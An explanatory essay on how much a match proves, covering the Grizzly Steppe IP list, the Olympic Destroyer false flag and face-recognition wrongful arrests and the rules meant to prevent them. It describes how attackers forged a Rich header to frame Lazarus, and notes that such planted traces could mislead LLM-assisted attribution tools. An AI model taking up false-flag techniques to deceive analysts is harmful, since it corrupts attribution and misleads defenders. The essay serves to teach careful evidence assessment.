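Many of the listed addresses belonged to services that anyone could use. The Intercept's *The U.S. Government Thinks Thousands of Russian Hackers Are Reading My Blog* (2017) compared the list with records of Tor, a volunteer network that hides users' addresses by passing their traffic through several computers. A website receives only the last computer's address, which thousands of people may share. At least 367 of the 876 addresses (42%) were or had been part of Tor, and better records raised the count to 426 (49%). The *Post* gave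 a figure of at least 30% for commonly used addresses, including servers run by Yahoo and Amazon.

Micah Lee, a writer for The Intercept, found more than 80,000 requests from addresses on the government's list in 14 months of his own blog's records. One of those requests was his own. He had used Tor to download a test file whose location nobody else knew, and Tor had routed his request through a listed address.

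The odds method from the opening section shows how little such a match can mean. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of companies under Russian attack would contact a particular Yahoo server in a given week, and so would 90% of other companies, because their staff read email. A match would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06. Now suppose that a different address belonged to a server that only the attackers used, and that 30% of their targets would contact it, compared with one in 10,000 other companies. That match would have a ratio of 3,000, but a scanner could report both matches with the same alert.

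A senior Homeland Security official defended the list by saying that Russian hackers deliberately hide among legitimate traffic, so defenders should examine any traffic from the addresses the hackers use. This is a reasonable argument for searching a company's records, but it also implies that the addresses alone could not identify a Russian attack. Dmitri Alperovitch, whose company CrowdStrike had blamed Russia for the attack on the Democratic Party, said nobody should attribute an attack purely from the report's indicators. Someone could therefore doubt the Vermont match without doubting the wider case against Russia.

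### A forged header at the Winter Olympics

The addresses on the Grizzly Steppe list were misleading because innocent people used them too. In the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, the attackers planted a misleading match.

On 9 February, the day of the opening ceremony, a program now called Olympic Destroyer wiped data from computers that supported the games. The Olympic website reportedly went offline, so people could not print their tickets, and the wireless network failed for reporters at the ceremony. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, examined an affected server at a hotel near the games.

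Kaspersky's researchers used their own similarity system to compare the program with known malicious software. The part that wiped files contained a "Rich header", a record that Microsoft's programming tools add automatically when they build a program. It lists the tools that produced the program's parts and how many parts came from each. The header matched software from Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. According to Security Affairs, Kaspersky called this a "100% match" and said there was no overlap with any other file it knew.

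A match like this looks much stronger than Robert Dillon's "93%", and the two headers did match. But a header is useful for attribution only if it describes the program it is attached to. The researchers checked whether it did, and Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, published their findings.

The header indicated that the program was built with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft product from the 1990s, which was correct for the older Lazarus program. But the Olympic program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and it began with code that only the 2010 version of Visual Studio produces. A genuine header would have listed the 2010 tools. When the researchers examined a nearly identical program built with those tools, its header was completely different from the Olympic program's.

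They concluded that somebody had copied the header from Lazarus's software. Another version of the wiping program, which someone in France had uploaded to a public virus-scanning service on the day of the attack, supported this because its header appeared genuine. According to its internal timestamp, the attackers built this version less than two hours after they hit the hotels. It also lacked the original's 60-minute delay before shutting computers down. Kaspersky suggested that the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to add the false header. Timestamps can be forged too, so the hurry is less certain than the mismatch between the header and the code.

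Kaspersky says it noticed the match on 13 February but held back from naming Lazarus because the evidence seemed too good to be true. A hunch like that could also lead an analyst to dismiss good evidence. Kaspersky's conclusion was convincing because of the check that followed, which anyone with the file can repeat.

### How a possible forgery limits a match

An ordinary match is usually either true or a coincidence. An analyst who faces a deceptive opponent also has to consider whether somebody arranged the match.

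Suppose Lazarus leaves this header in half of its attacks, and another group's program has a one-in-a-billion chance of having the same header by accident. The likelihood ratio would be 500 million. If one in 100 rival attacks included a copy of the header, the ratio would fall to about 50. A better similarity system would hardly raise it, because such a system can reduce accidental matches but not planted ones.

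The forgery also did not clear Lazarus completely. Lazarus could have put a clumsy imitation of its own work into the program to make analysts look elsewhere. That seems much less likely than an imitation by someone else, since a group that wants to avoid blame would do better to leave out the Lazarus header.

### Several suspects in the same program

Other researchers found resemblances to other attackers. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the American company Cisco, reviewed the case against each attacker.

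Lazarus was a suspect partly because both programs wiped only the first 4,096 bytes of large files. But a published analysis had described that method, so an imitator could have copied it. Another company, Intezer Labs, had found that Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5% of its code with a tool used by APT3, a group usually linked to China, but that tool was based on Mimikatz, a password-stealing program that anyone can download. Recorded Future notes that analysts can measure the exact percentage of bytes two programs share but still need expertise to interpret the result.

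Olympic Destroyer also resembled NotPetya, which had spread around the world in June 2017. Both moved between computers by misusing legitimate Windows functions, and both passed stolen passwords to their main component in the same way. Olympic Destroyer also contained unused definitions that appeared in public code for an attack technique NotPetya had used. Talos thought these were probably another trap but might be remnants of an abandoned feature, and it declined to name anyone as responsible for the attack.

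In October 2020 the British and American governments blamed Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, for both NotPetya and the Olympic attack. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) states that the unit tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) alleges that two officers developed parts of both malware programs. No court had tested these accusations.

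If the accusations are right, the resemblance to NotPetya was a real clue, and the unused definitions may have been left over rather than planted to mislead. In that case, the false trail wrongly implicated North Korea and also gave careful analysts a reason to distrust evidence that pointed towards the right people. Talos was still right not to name a suspect, because it could not tell the genuine clues from the planted ones with the evidence it had.

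### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies teach a method for situations like this, called analysis of competing hypotheses. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, set it out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists all the plausible explanations and compares every piece of evidence with each one, instead of looking for support for a favourite. She gives most weight to evidence that fits some explanations and not others, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. She then checks whether her conclusion depends on one or two items that might be wrong or deceptive.

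Here is how part of the evidence on Olympic Destroyer might look:

| Evidence | Lazarus did it | NotPetya's authors posed as Lazarus | Another group posed as Lazarus |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wipes files as Lazarus's software does | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| It contains code based on Mimikatz | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Its header does not describe its own code | Hard to explain | Fits | Fits |
| It passes on passwords as NotPetya did | Possible by copying | Fits well | Possible by copying |

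The first two rows fit every explanation, so even if they look striking, they do not help us choose one. The false header is evidence against Lazarus. Only the last row favours NotPetya's authors over another impostor, and only slightly if copying was easy.

The method can only compare explanations that somebody has thought of. An analyst who listed North Korea, China and Russia but forgot impostors might have counted the header as the best evidence that North Korea was responsible.

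### Probability and confidence

Britain's statement about Unit 74455 gives both a probability and a level of confidence, which people often confuse. Its National Cyber Security Centre assessed "with high confidence" that the unit was "almost certainly (95%+)" responsible. The percentage is the estimated probability that the claim is true, and the level of confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate are. An analyst could estimate a 60% probability that a suspect is responsible, but with low confidence, if one new document might easily change her mind.

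The statement covers nine operations, including the Olympic attack. If each attribution had a 95% chance of being right and the errors were independent, the chance that all nine were right would be only 63% (0.95⁹). The real figure is probably higher, because the government means at least 95%, and evidence that links one operation to the unit can support the others. But the statement doesn't include the evidence, so an outsider can't check the probability or the confidence.

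### Does the method reduce confirmation bias?

The experimental evidence for analysis of competing hypotheses is weak. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) tested the method on professionals, half of whom had worked in intelligence. Both groups gave too much weight to evidence for the explanation they preferred. The method reduced this bias only among those who had never worked in intelligence.

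In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Analysts trained in the method skipped some of its steps. The study found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that analysts who used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses were slightly less accurate than those who did not. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then combining several analysts' estimates, cut the average error by 61%. However, combining estimates works best when people make different mistakes, and a planted clue may mislead everyone in the same way.

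None of these experiments tested whether analysts could spot forged evidence. The method might still help if it makes analysts write down imitation of the group as a possibility. Blind verification could help too, since a second analyst who did not know Lazarus was a suspect would have less reason to make the evidence fit that group.

### Tests of AI systems

Researchers have begun to test whether language models can do this work. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Emanuele Mezzi, Fabio Massacci and Katja Tuma (2025) gave three models tasks based on 350 cyber threat reports. The models did not perform well enough on reports of realistic length, gave inconsistent answers and were overconfident. Newer models have since replaced these three, so the results may not apply to current systems.

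*Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) divides attribution into smaller tasks. In one, a model picks the most plausible attackers from a set of candidates. In another, it decides whether a trace is deliberately misleading, such as text planted to imitate another group's tools. Testing these skills separately is sensible, because a model that is good at spotting resemblances could be especially easy to fool with a forged resemblance. The first task also needs cases where the true attacker is not among the candidates, just as face recognition tests need people who are not in the gallery.

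The model must also explain which evidence best supports its conclusion. The researchers score the explanation with BLEU, which measures how much its wording overlaps with a reference answer. BLEU is a poor test of reasoning, since an explanation could use most of the right words and still rely on the forged header.

*AURA* (2025) presents a system in which several AI agents work together on an attribution. If such agents all relied on the same reports, their agreement would be weak evidence that the attribution was correct. Similarly, the ten copies of a face-matching algorithm sometimes agreed on the wrong person.

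Language models may also help attackers by making it easier to imitate another group's code and methods. More of the matches that analysts find would then be planted. In the earlier example, if the share of rival attacks that copy Lazarus's header rose from one in 100 to one in 10, the likelihood ratio would fall from 50 to 5.

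## Rules and procedures meant to prevent action on a match alone

Many police departments that use face recognition share a basic rule that a match is a lead and that officers need further evidence before they arrest anyone. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky considered the case of a detective who allegedly ignored this rule.

### Osorio v. Kilmer

On 30 August 2024 a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash a cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller thought his Texas driving licence was fake and refused, and he left. The bank's cameras had a clear view of his face.

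Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the video through face recognition software. It returned a booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook profile picture under another name, according to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*. Kilmer concluded that the profile was Osorio's, but the court record does not give his reasons. The second name should have made him more cautious, because the software might have found two different men. Judging from the images in the case, Osorio and the man at the bank were both Black and had facial hair, but their heads, haircuts, features and complexions differed.

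Kilmer signed a criminal complaint stating that he had found the booking photograph with investigative tools and compared it with the video, and that the men matched. Police arrested Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, in Florida in January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky. He spent 15 days in custody before his release on bail. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the other man was at the bank.

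Osorio sued, and Kilmer asked Judge S. Chad Meredith to rule in his favour before either side had gathered evidence. Meredith refused, writing that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

A warrant normally protects an officer from a claim of false arrest, but not if the officer knowingly or recklessly misled the judge who issued it and the application would not have shown probable cause without the misleading parts. Kilmer's complaint connected Osorio with the bank only through its reference to investigative tools and its claim that the photographs matched.

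Kilmer cited an earlier case in which an officer had not checked information from an FBI file. Meredith replied that nobody in that case had accused the officer of misleading a judge, and that failing to check the FBI's work was different from failing to check an AI's. The second reason is weaker, since the FBI wrongly identified a fingerprint as Brandon Mayfield's.

Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, arguing that no court had yet declared it unconstitutional to rely only on face recognition. Meredith found the principle in earlier decisions about unreliable evidence and false statements, and thought the violation was obvious even without them. To illustrate, he described a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, about each person in the street, then requests a warrant based on his "investigative tools".

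The comparison understates the software's value as evidence a little, as Meredith partly acknowledged. The toy's answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, whereas the first-ranked candidate in the opening section's example was the culprit 47.5% of the time. American courts do not require a probability above 50% for probable cause, so a search with a good image and a high threshold might sometimes be enough by itself. The ruling is stronger where it relies on Kilmer's alleged failure to tell the court about the search and on the visible differences between the two men.

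At this stage Meredith had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and could still win immunity if the evidence shows that he did more than Osorio alleges. The decision does not bind other courts, and Meredith did not have to say how much corroboration would have been enough.

Another federal judge, Judith Levy, had already reached a different result in a case with slightly more evidence. In August 2025 she dismissed Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit against Detroit police, who had arrested Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, according to Ed White's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*. Levy found the arrest troubling but held that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. The victim had picked Woodruff from a lineup after a face search, and the officer did not immediately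 know of anything that ruled her out as an accomplice.

The two decisions are compatible because Kilmer allegedly had only a match, while the Detroit officer also had a witness. But a witness's choice from a lineup of close lookalikes is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 in Argueta and colleagues' experiment. An officer might therefore meet the constitutional standard, as Levy applied it, with evidence that leaves a large chance of arresting the wrong person, so stricter protection has to come from elsewhere.

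### Departments that already had the rule

Florence's policy treated face recognition as guidance and required further investigation before officers could establish probable cause. Several other departments had a similar rule or procedure.

| Department | Rule or procedure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Florence, Kentucky | No probable cause without further investigation | A detective obtained a warrant for Osorio, allegedly on a match alone |
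| Jacksonville Beach, Florida | Results are "strictly investigative leads" | An officer obtained a warrant for Robert Dillon after a lineup |
| Reno, Nevada | Corroboration required, according to the arresting officer | He arrested Jason Killinger without any |
| Detroit, 2023 | Three sign-offs | An officer obtained a warrant for Woodruff after a lineup |
| West Fargo, North Dakota | No exclusive reliance on a match | An investigator reportedly did not seek a warrant for Angela Lipps |

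The three sign-offs were part of a policy that Detroit adopted after Robert Williams's arrest, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). The policy was apparently in force by the time Woodruff was arrested.

West Fargo is the one encouraging example, although the account comes from Lipps's lawyers. Biometric Update reports that the West Fargo and state policies both prohibited officers from relying on a match alone. Detectives in Fargo, which had no written policy, sought the warrant.

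These cases prove that the rule is not enough, but like the list of known wrongful arrests, they can't show how often it works. To measure compliance, a department would have to count all its searches and the leads it pursued, and record the evidence it had before each arrest.

In the Reno arrest of September 2023, an officer broke the rule despite having contrary evidence. A casino's face recognition system had matched Killinger with a man the casino had banned. Killinger's driving licence identified him as a different person, but the officer suggested that an employee of the state's licensing agency might have helped him obtain it. The FBI had explained away Mayfield's lack of travel records in a similar way.

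A prosecutor could not confirm that Killinger was the banned man and referred the case to a detective, who watched video of both men and saw that they were different people. Court records indicate that the department ordered the detective not to write a report on her conclusion, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. The casino's security director testified that about 10% of the system's alerts were false. A former guard said up to half were, and described false alerts with similarity scores of 100%.

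The officer who arrested Killinger took full responsibility in testimony in January 2026 and agreed that an arrest based on a facial recognition match required corroboration, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. His testimony suggests that an officer can know the rule and still not apply it, although Killinger's lawyers argue that poor training makes the city liable too. Two ACLU lawyers, Yu and Wessler, include Killinger in their list of cases, so his appears to be the Nevada case missing from the list of 14 in Dillon's complaint.

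A rule can also fail because it doesn't define "further evidence", as in Jacksonville Beach. Kilmer could believe that comparing the photographs himself was enough, though he was relying on the same resemblance that had produced the match.

### Searches that somebody else runs

A police department's rules on face searches may not apply when someone outside the department runs the search. In 2021 police jailed Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma for bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had sent the thief's picture to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name.

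An investigator told police in one Maryland county that face recognition had identified a woman as a suspect, but did not say who had run the search or how. According to Yu and Wessler, police in two other counties learned only that somebody had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. Even a conscientious detective in those two counties might not have known that a rule on face recognition applied.

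Lawyers for Williams, who spent six months in jail, want the Maryland forces to stop relying on searches by outside organisations, according to Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026). This would also remove some useful leads. A less drastic rule would let police use an outside search only if they knew who ran it, which image and gallery it used, and what other matches it returned.

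The organisation that runs a search can also set conditions for the police who use it. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which operates Florida's statewide system, said its agreement with Jacksonville Beach police required the department to send officers for training, according to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*. Such a condition has little effect unless the operator checks attendance and cuts off departments that don't comply.

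### What Detroit agreed to

Robert Williams's June 2024 settlement with Detroit goes further than a lead-only rule because it specifies some evidence that does not count. When police searched for the thief in Williams's case, the city had no face recognition policy and had not trained officers to use the technology properly, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The police chief at the time of the arrest later called the investigation "clearly sloppy", Williams's lawyers noted in their ACLU complaint.

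Detroit paid Williams $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The city also accepted rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. Police may not arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition search, or on a search followed directly by a lineup. They must also have independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime before they hold the lineup, according to the ACLU of Michigan.

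The restriction on lineups matters because a witness who has picked an innocent man may later remember his face as the culprit's. The opening section's figures give a rough idea of how many such mistakes the restriction could prevent. Suppose detectives receive 200 first-ranked names, of which 95 are right and 105 wrong. If they show each person to a witness, and the witnesses choose as the students did in Argueta and colleagues' experiment, the witnesses will pick about 52 culprits and 21 innocent people.

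Now suppose detectives must find evidence such as phone records before holding a lineup, and they find it for 80% of the culprits and 1% of the innocent people. Only 76 culprits and one innocent person would reach a lineup. Witnesses would then pick about 42 of the culprits, and would pick an innocent person about once in every five such batches of 200 names.

| Rule | Culprits picked | Innocent people picked |
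|---|---|---|
| Lineup for every name | 52 | 21 |
| Independent evidence first | 42 | 0.2 |
| Independent evidence first, but ignored in one case in ten | 43 | 2.3 |

In this example, the rule makes police miss ten identifications of real culprits, some of whom they might catch by other means. The rule has a large benefit even if detectives sometimes break it, but the benefit would be smaller if the evidence were weaker. If police accepted evidence that also fit 10% of innocent people, witnesses would pick about two innocent people even if every detective followed the rule.

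Yu and Wessler count 14 known wrongful arrests, at least seven of which involved a lineup tainted by a face search. In others, including Kimberlee Williams's, the only confirmation was an officer's comparison of the photographs, which would also no longer be enough under Detroit's rules.

The *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) also requires examiners and investigators to complete report forms for each search. Examiners must disclose important details, including anything that made the search less reliable, to detectives, courts and lawyers, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*. In Dillon's case, the detective could have learned from such a form how many other candidates there were and that the picture was a phone photograph.

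### What the audit can reveal

Detroit's police also had to audit past cases in which they used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. According to Acker and O'Hara (2023), in *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the audit goes back to 22 February 2017 and was due within 180 days of the agreement. If police learn that they arrested someone without independent evidence, they must tell a prosecutor.

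This could uncover mistakes that no lawsuit would. Phil Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, said that people charged on the basis of a search and a lineup often face heavy pressure to plead guilty. An innocent person who pleaded guilty would have a conviction and would be unlikely to appear on a list of known wrongful arrests.

The audit has two weaknesses as a test of compliance. The police department's own Civil Rights Division carries it out, although the court can enforce the agreement. It also looks mainly at arrests from before the settlement, so it can show how often detectives used to act without independent evidence. Showing whether they have stopped would require a similar review of later cases.

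The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) describes the rules as the best in the country for police who insist on using the technology. The ACLU negotiated the rules, so it is partly judging its own work. Yu and Wessler's list includes no Detroit arrest after June 2024, which is mildly encouraging. But the list came nearly two years after the settlement, and some wrongful arrests have taken longer than that to become public.

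### State laws

American states have written the corroboration rule in different ways, and some of the differences affect what a detective can do.

| State | Main restriction on arrests |
|---|---|
| Washington | A match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause |
| Maryland | The same, with additional evidence that police obtained independently |
| Indiana | A match and a lineup together are not enough |
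| Virginia | A match cannot appear in an affidavit to establish probable cause |
| Kentucky | Police who use the technology must have a policy |

David Rocah of the ACLU of Maryland complains that the state did not specify what further investigation a match requires under its 2024 law. His organisation had asked the state to do so when legislators passed the law and again when the state police wrote model policies. Indiana's law is more useful to a detective because it names the most common inadequate combination of evidence.

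Virginia's 2022 law keeps matches, which are weak evidence, out of affidavits, but this can make a lineup look like stronger evidence. If the affidavit includes the lineup but not the match, the judge may think the witness independently recognised someone whom police suspected for other reasons. The law does let defendants use a match that points to someone else.

A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet requires algorithms that NIST has tested and a minimum accuracy across demographic groups, but it leaves the percentage blank for each department to fill in. Testing would exclude poor software, but an accurate program can still return an innocent person as a match when the culprit is not in the gallery.

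Under the Kentucky League of Cities' (2025) template for the state's cities, a breach can lead only to internal discipline or criminal charges. Osorio was still able to sue under federal law. Meredith treated the Florence policy as a warning to Kilmer that he could not rely on AI alone, so a rule that failed to prevent an arrest may still help the person arrested win a lawsuit.

By November 2026, a New Jersey legislative committee had advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech. How much the bill would protect people depends on whether a lineup or an officer's own comparison would count as evidence in addition to the match.

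Rules can also regulate the search itself. Jones (2026), in *The Face of Criminality*, proposes requiring a warrant for face recognition searches. This would protect privacy and discourage searches over trivial crimes, but it would do less to prevent false matches, because a judge approving a search cannot know whom it will return or how closely that person will resemble the culprit.

### Europe's two-person rule

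To make the checking of matches more reliable, the European Union's AI Act requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately verify and confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. Remote biometric identification means recognising people, usually at a distance and without their participation, by comparing them with a database. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as a phone's face lock.

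The two-person rule does not apply to police, border, migration or asylum work where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A mistaken identification is most likely to end in detention in these fields, so how much the rule protects people will depend on how often governments use this exception.

The Act separately bars police who search recorded images from relying solely on the system's output to make a decision that has harmful legal consequences for someone. Police also need permission from a judge or an official body for many such searches, but not for a first attempt to identify a suspect from objective facts linked to a crime. The searches for the Detroit thief and the man in the McDonald's would probably have been exempt from needing permission.

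These requirements were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July postponed them and the other main duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Europe therefore has no evidence yet on how well the two-person rule works.

### Are two checks independent?

The Act requires two people to check a match separately, but it does not require either of them to do so without knowing the system's result. An explanatory passage allows one of them to be the system's operator. If both people see the word "match" before they look at the faces, it can influence both checks.

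In an experiment by Howard and colleagues, volunteers accepted 25% of false pairs when they had seen the label "same person" and 19% without it. If two such reviewers made unrelated mistakes, both would accept a false pair about 6% of the time with the label (0.25²) and about 4% without it.

But a close resemblance tends to mislead both reviewers, as it could with Mayfield's print. Suppose half of all false pairs are easy to reject and half are close lookalikes, and each reviewer accepts 5% of the easy pairs and 45% of the lookalikes. Each reviewer still accepts 25% of false pairs overall, but both would now accept the same false pair about 10% of the time ((0.05² + 0.45²) ÷ 2). Hiding the machine's answer would not remove this source of agreement.

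Requiring two people to agree also causes more correct matches to be rejected. The volunteers who saw the label accepted 72% of true pairs, so two of them deciding independently would both accept only 52%. Skilled examiners with good photographs would reject far fewer, which is a good reason for the Act to require competence as well as a second person.

A face recognition match can lead police to an innocent person even when two reviewers have correctly confirmed it. In Jacksonville, Florida, someone took photographs of a supermarket manager named Nick from the internet and sent them to an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl. Police used face recognition to identify the man in the photographs and arrested him, according to The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026). The match was correct, so a second reviewer would have confirmed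 it.

Nick spent a night in jail, then had to live apart from his children, and lost $45,000 in wages and legal fees. To find the mistake, police needed evidence of who had sent the messages, such as account or internet connection records. Detroit's requirement for evidence linking the suspect to the crime would help in such a case, but a rule about confirming the face would not.

### Examining the trace before the suspect

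The FBI's fingerprint examiners now use a form of sequential unmasking, in which they describe a crime-scene print before they see a suspect's. Before opening the candidate list, a face analyst could likewise write down the visible features in the probe image, such as a mole or the shape of an ear, and decide whether the image is clear enough to compare. In a stricter version that Itiel Dror and several colleagues proposed in 2015, examiners can revise their first description only within limits and must record any changes.

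Fingerprint examiners often revise which features they mark in a print. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2015), in *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between analysis and comparison*, had 170 examiners mark the features in a print before and after they saw a possible match. In 90.3% of identifications, the examiners added or removed at least one of the points where a ridge ends or splits. In the study's one false identification, the examiner had added almost all of the supporting points during the comparison.

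Most of the 90.3% were correct identifications, so a changed description is not evidence of a mistake. A clear print can help an examiner notice a real detail she had missed, but a long list of late additions is a useful warning. The researchers did not compare sequential unmasking with an ordinary procedure, so their results show how often it would expose a change, but not how many false identifications it would prevent.

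The procedure's main drawbacks are that it takes more time and reduces flexibility. An analyst must describe every probe fully, even those for which the search returns no plausible candidate. She may also report more comparisons as inconclusive, including some that involve the real culprit. The procedure does not prevent errors caused by a resemblance that was visible from the start, such as the ten points that Mayfield's fingerprint shared with the print from Madrid.

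### Evidence lineups

An evidence lineup hides which sample belongs to the suspect. Someone other than the examiner prepares a set containing the probe photograph and several faces, all but one of them belonging to people known to be innocent. An examiner who expects a match therefore cannot simply approve the one face she is shown, as she could with a single pair of photographs.

In *Procedural bias in forensic science examinations of human hair*, Larry Miller (1987) tested whether lineups reduce errors in comparing hair. Students trained in hair comparison made errors in 30.4% of cases when they received a single suspect's sample, as is usual, and in 3.8% when it was one of several in a lineup. The experiment was small, used students, and concerned hair, which is much less reliable evidence than a clear photograph or fingerprint.

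The procedure also lets a laboratory discover errors without waiting for a wrongful arrest, because an examiner who picks a known innocent person has clearly made a mistake. Over hundreds of cases, a department would learn how often its own staff make false matches on its own images, which the experiments with volunteers cannot measure.

Suitable fillers for a face search are hard to find. Choosing people who resemble the candidate would repeat the problem with Dillon's photo lineup. Using the other people on the candidate list would avoid that, but one of them may be the culprit. A department could instead run the probe through a separate gallery of people who could not have committed the crime and take the closest results. The gallery would have to be large, because a small one would produce weaker lookalikes.

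Using an evidence lineup in every shoplifting case would be expensive. It makes more sense for a final comparison before an arrest than for an analyst's first look at hundreds of candidates. It also cannot make up for missing evidence about the crime, since an examiner could correctly pick Nick's face from any number of fillers without showing that Nick committed the crime.

### Telling the judge

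A judge can act as an independent check only if the application describes the search. The phrase about investigative tools in Kilmer's complaint could have meant anything from a witness's tip to a fingerprint comparison.

Concealing a facial recognition search can also damage a prosecution. In a Cleveland murder case, police used a Clearview AI match to get a warrant to search Qeyeon Tolbert's home without telling the judge about the match. Judge Richard McMonagle threw out the evidence from the search and compared the match to an anonymous informant's tip, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. Like a match, an anonymous tip may well be right, and it becomes stronger if police check its details.

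Prosecutors appealed. Defence lawyers argue that the detective misled the judge by presenting the match as a positive identification and leaving out Clearview's warning that its results are only leads (Kessler, Thaxter and colleagues, *State v. Tolbert*). The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers was still filing arguments in the case in April 2026 (NACDL, 2026). This part of the dispute would have been avoided if the application had described the match as a lead and included the warning.

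A warrant application needs to do more than mention the search, since the judge in Dillon's case knew about the "93% match" and still signed the warrant. A useful application would also give the image quality, the candidate's rank, the number of other candidates, and any evidence against the suspect. It would state that police put the suspect in the lineup because of the search, so that the judge would not treat one resemblance as two separate pieces of evidence.

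This kind of disclosure takes very little work, since the police already have the information or should have obtained it. Its effect on judges is uncertain. Some would refuse weak applications, but others might approve them as readily as before. Even then, defendants could use the information to challenge the case against them. Detroit's settlement requires police and prosecutors to tell defence lawyers when they have used face recognition, according to Michigan Public.

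### Whether police should search at all

Police argue that they should keep the technology and correct how people use it, which is how the Pinellas sheriff's office responded to Dillon's arrest. The argument has some merit, since simple checks would have cleared most of the people in these cases. A ban would also deprive detectives of the 95 correct names in the example of 200. Witnesses and anonymous tips can lead police to innocent people too, so a ban might replace some mistakes with others.

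Supporters of a ban can answer that police have had years to follow their own rules. More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions have stopped their police from using face recognition, according to Yu and Wessler. A ban is also easier to enforce in one respect, because an auditor only has to check whether a search took place, not whether the other evidence was independent.

Police can get around bans, however. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked other forces to run searches for them despite local bans. Kimberlee Williams's case suggests that a ban would also need to cover names police receive from banks, casinos and email lists.

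The choice between a ban and rules like Detroit's depends partly on how many crimes the searches solve that police could not have solved otherwise, which cannot be determined from arrest totals. A ban would do little harm if the number is small, but Detroit's rules look better if it is large, provided that police obey them in nearly every case and let outsiders check. The federal court's power to enforce those rules ends in 2028, after which the department could relax them.
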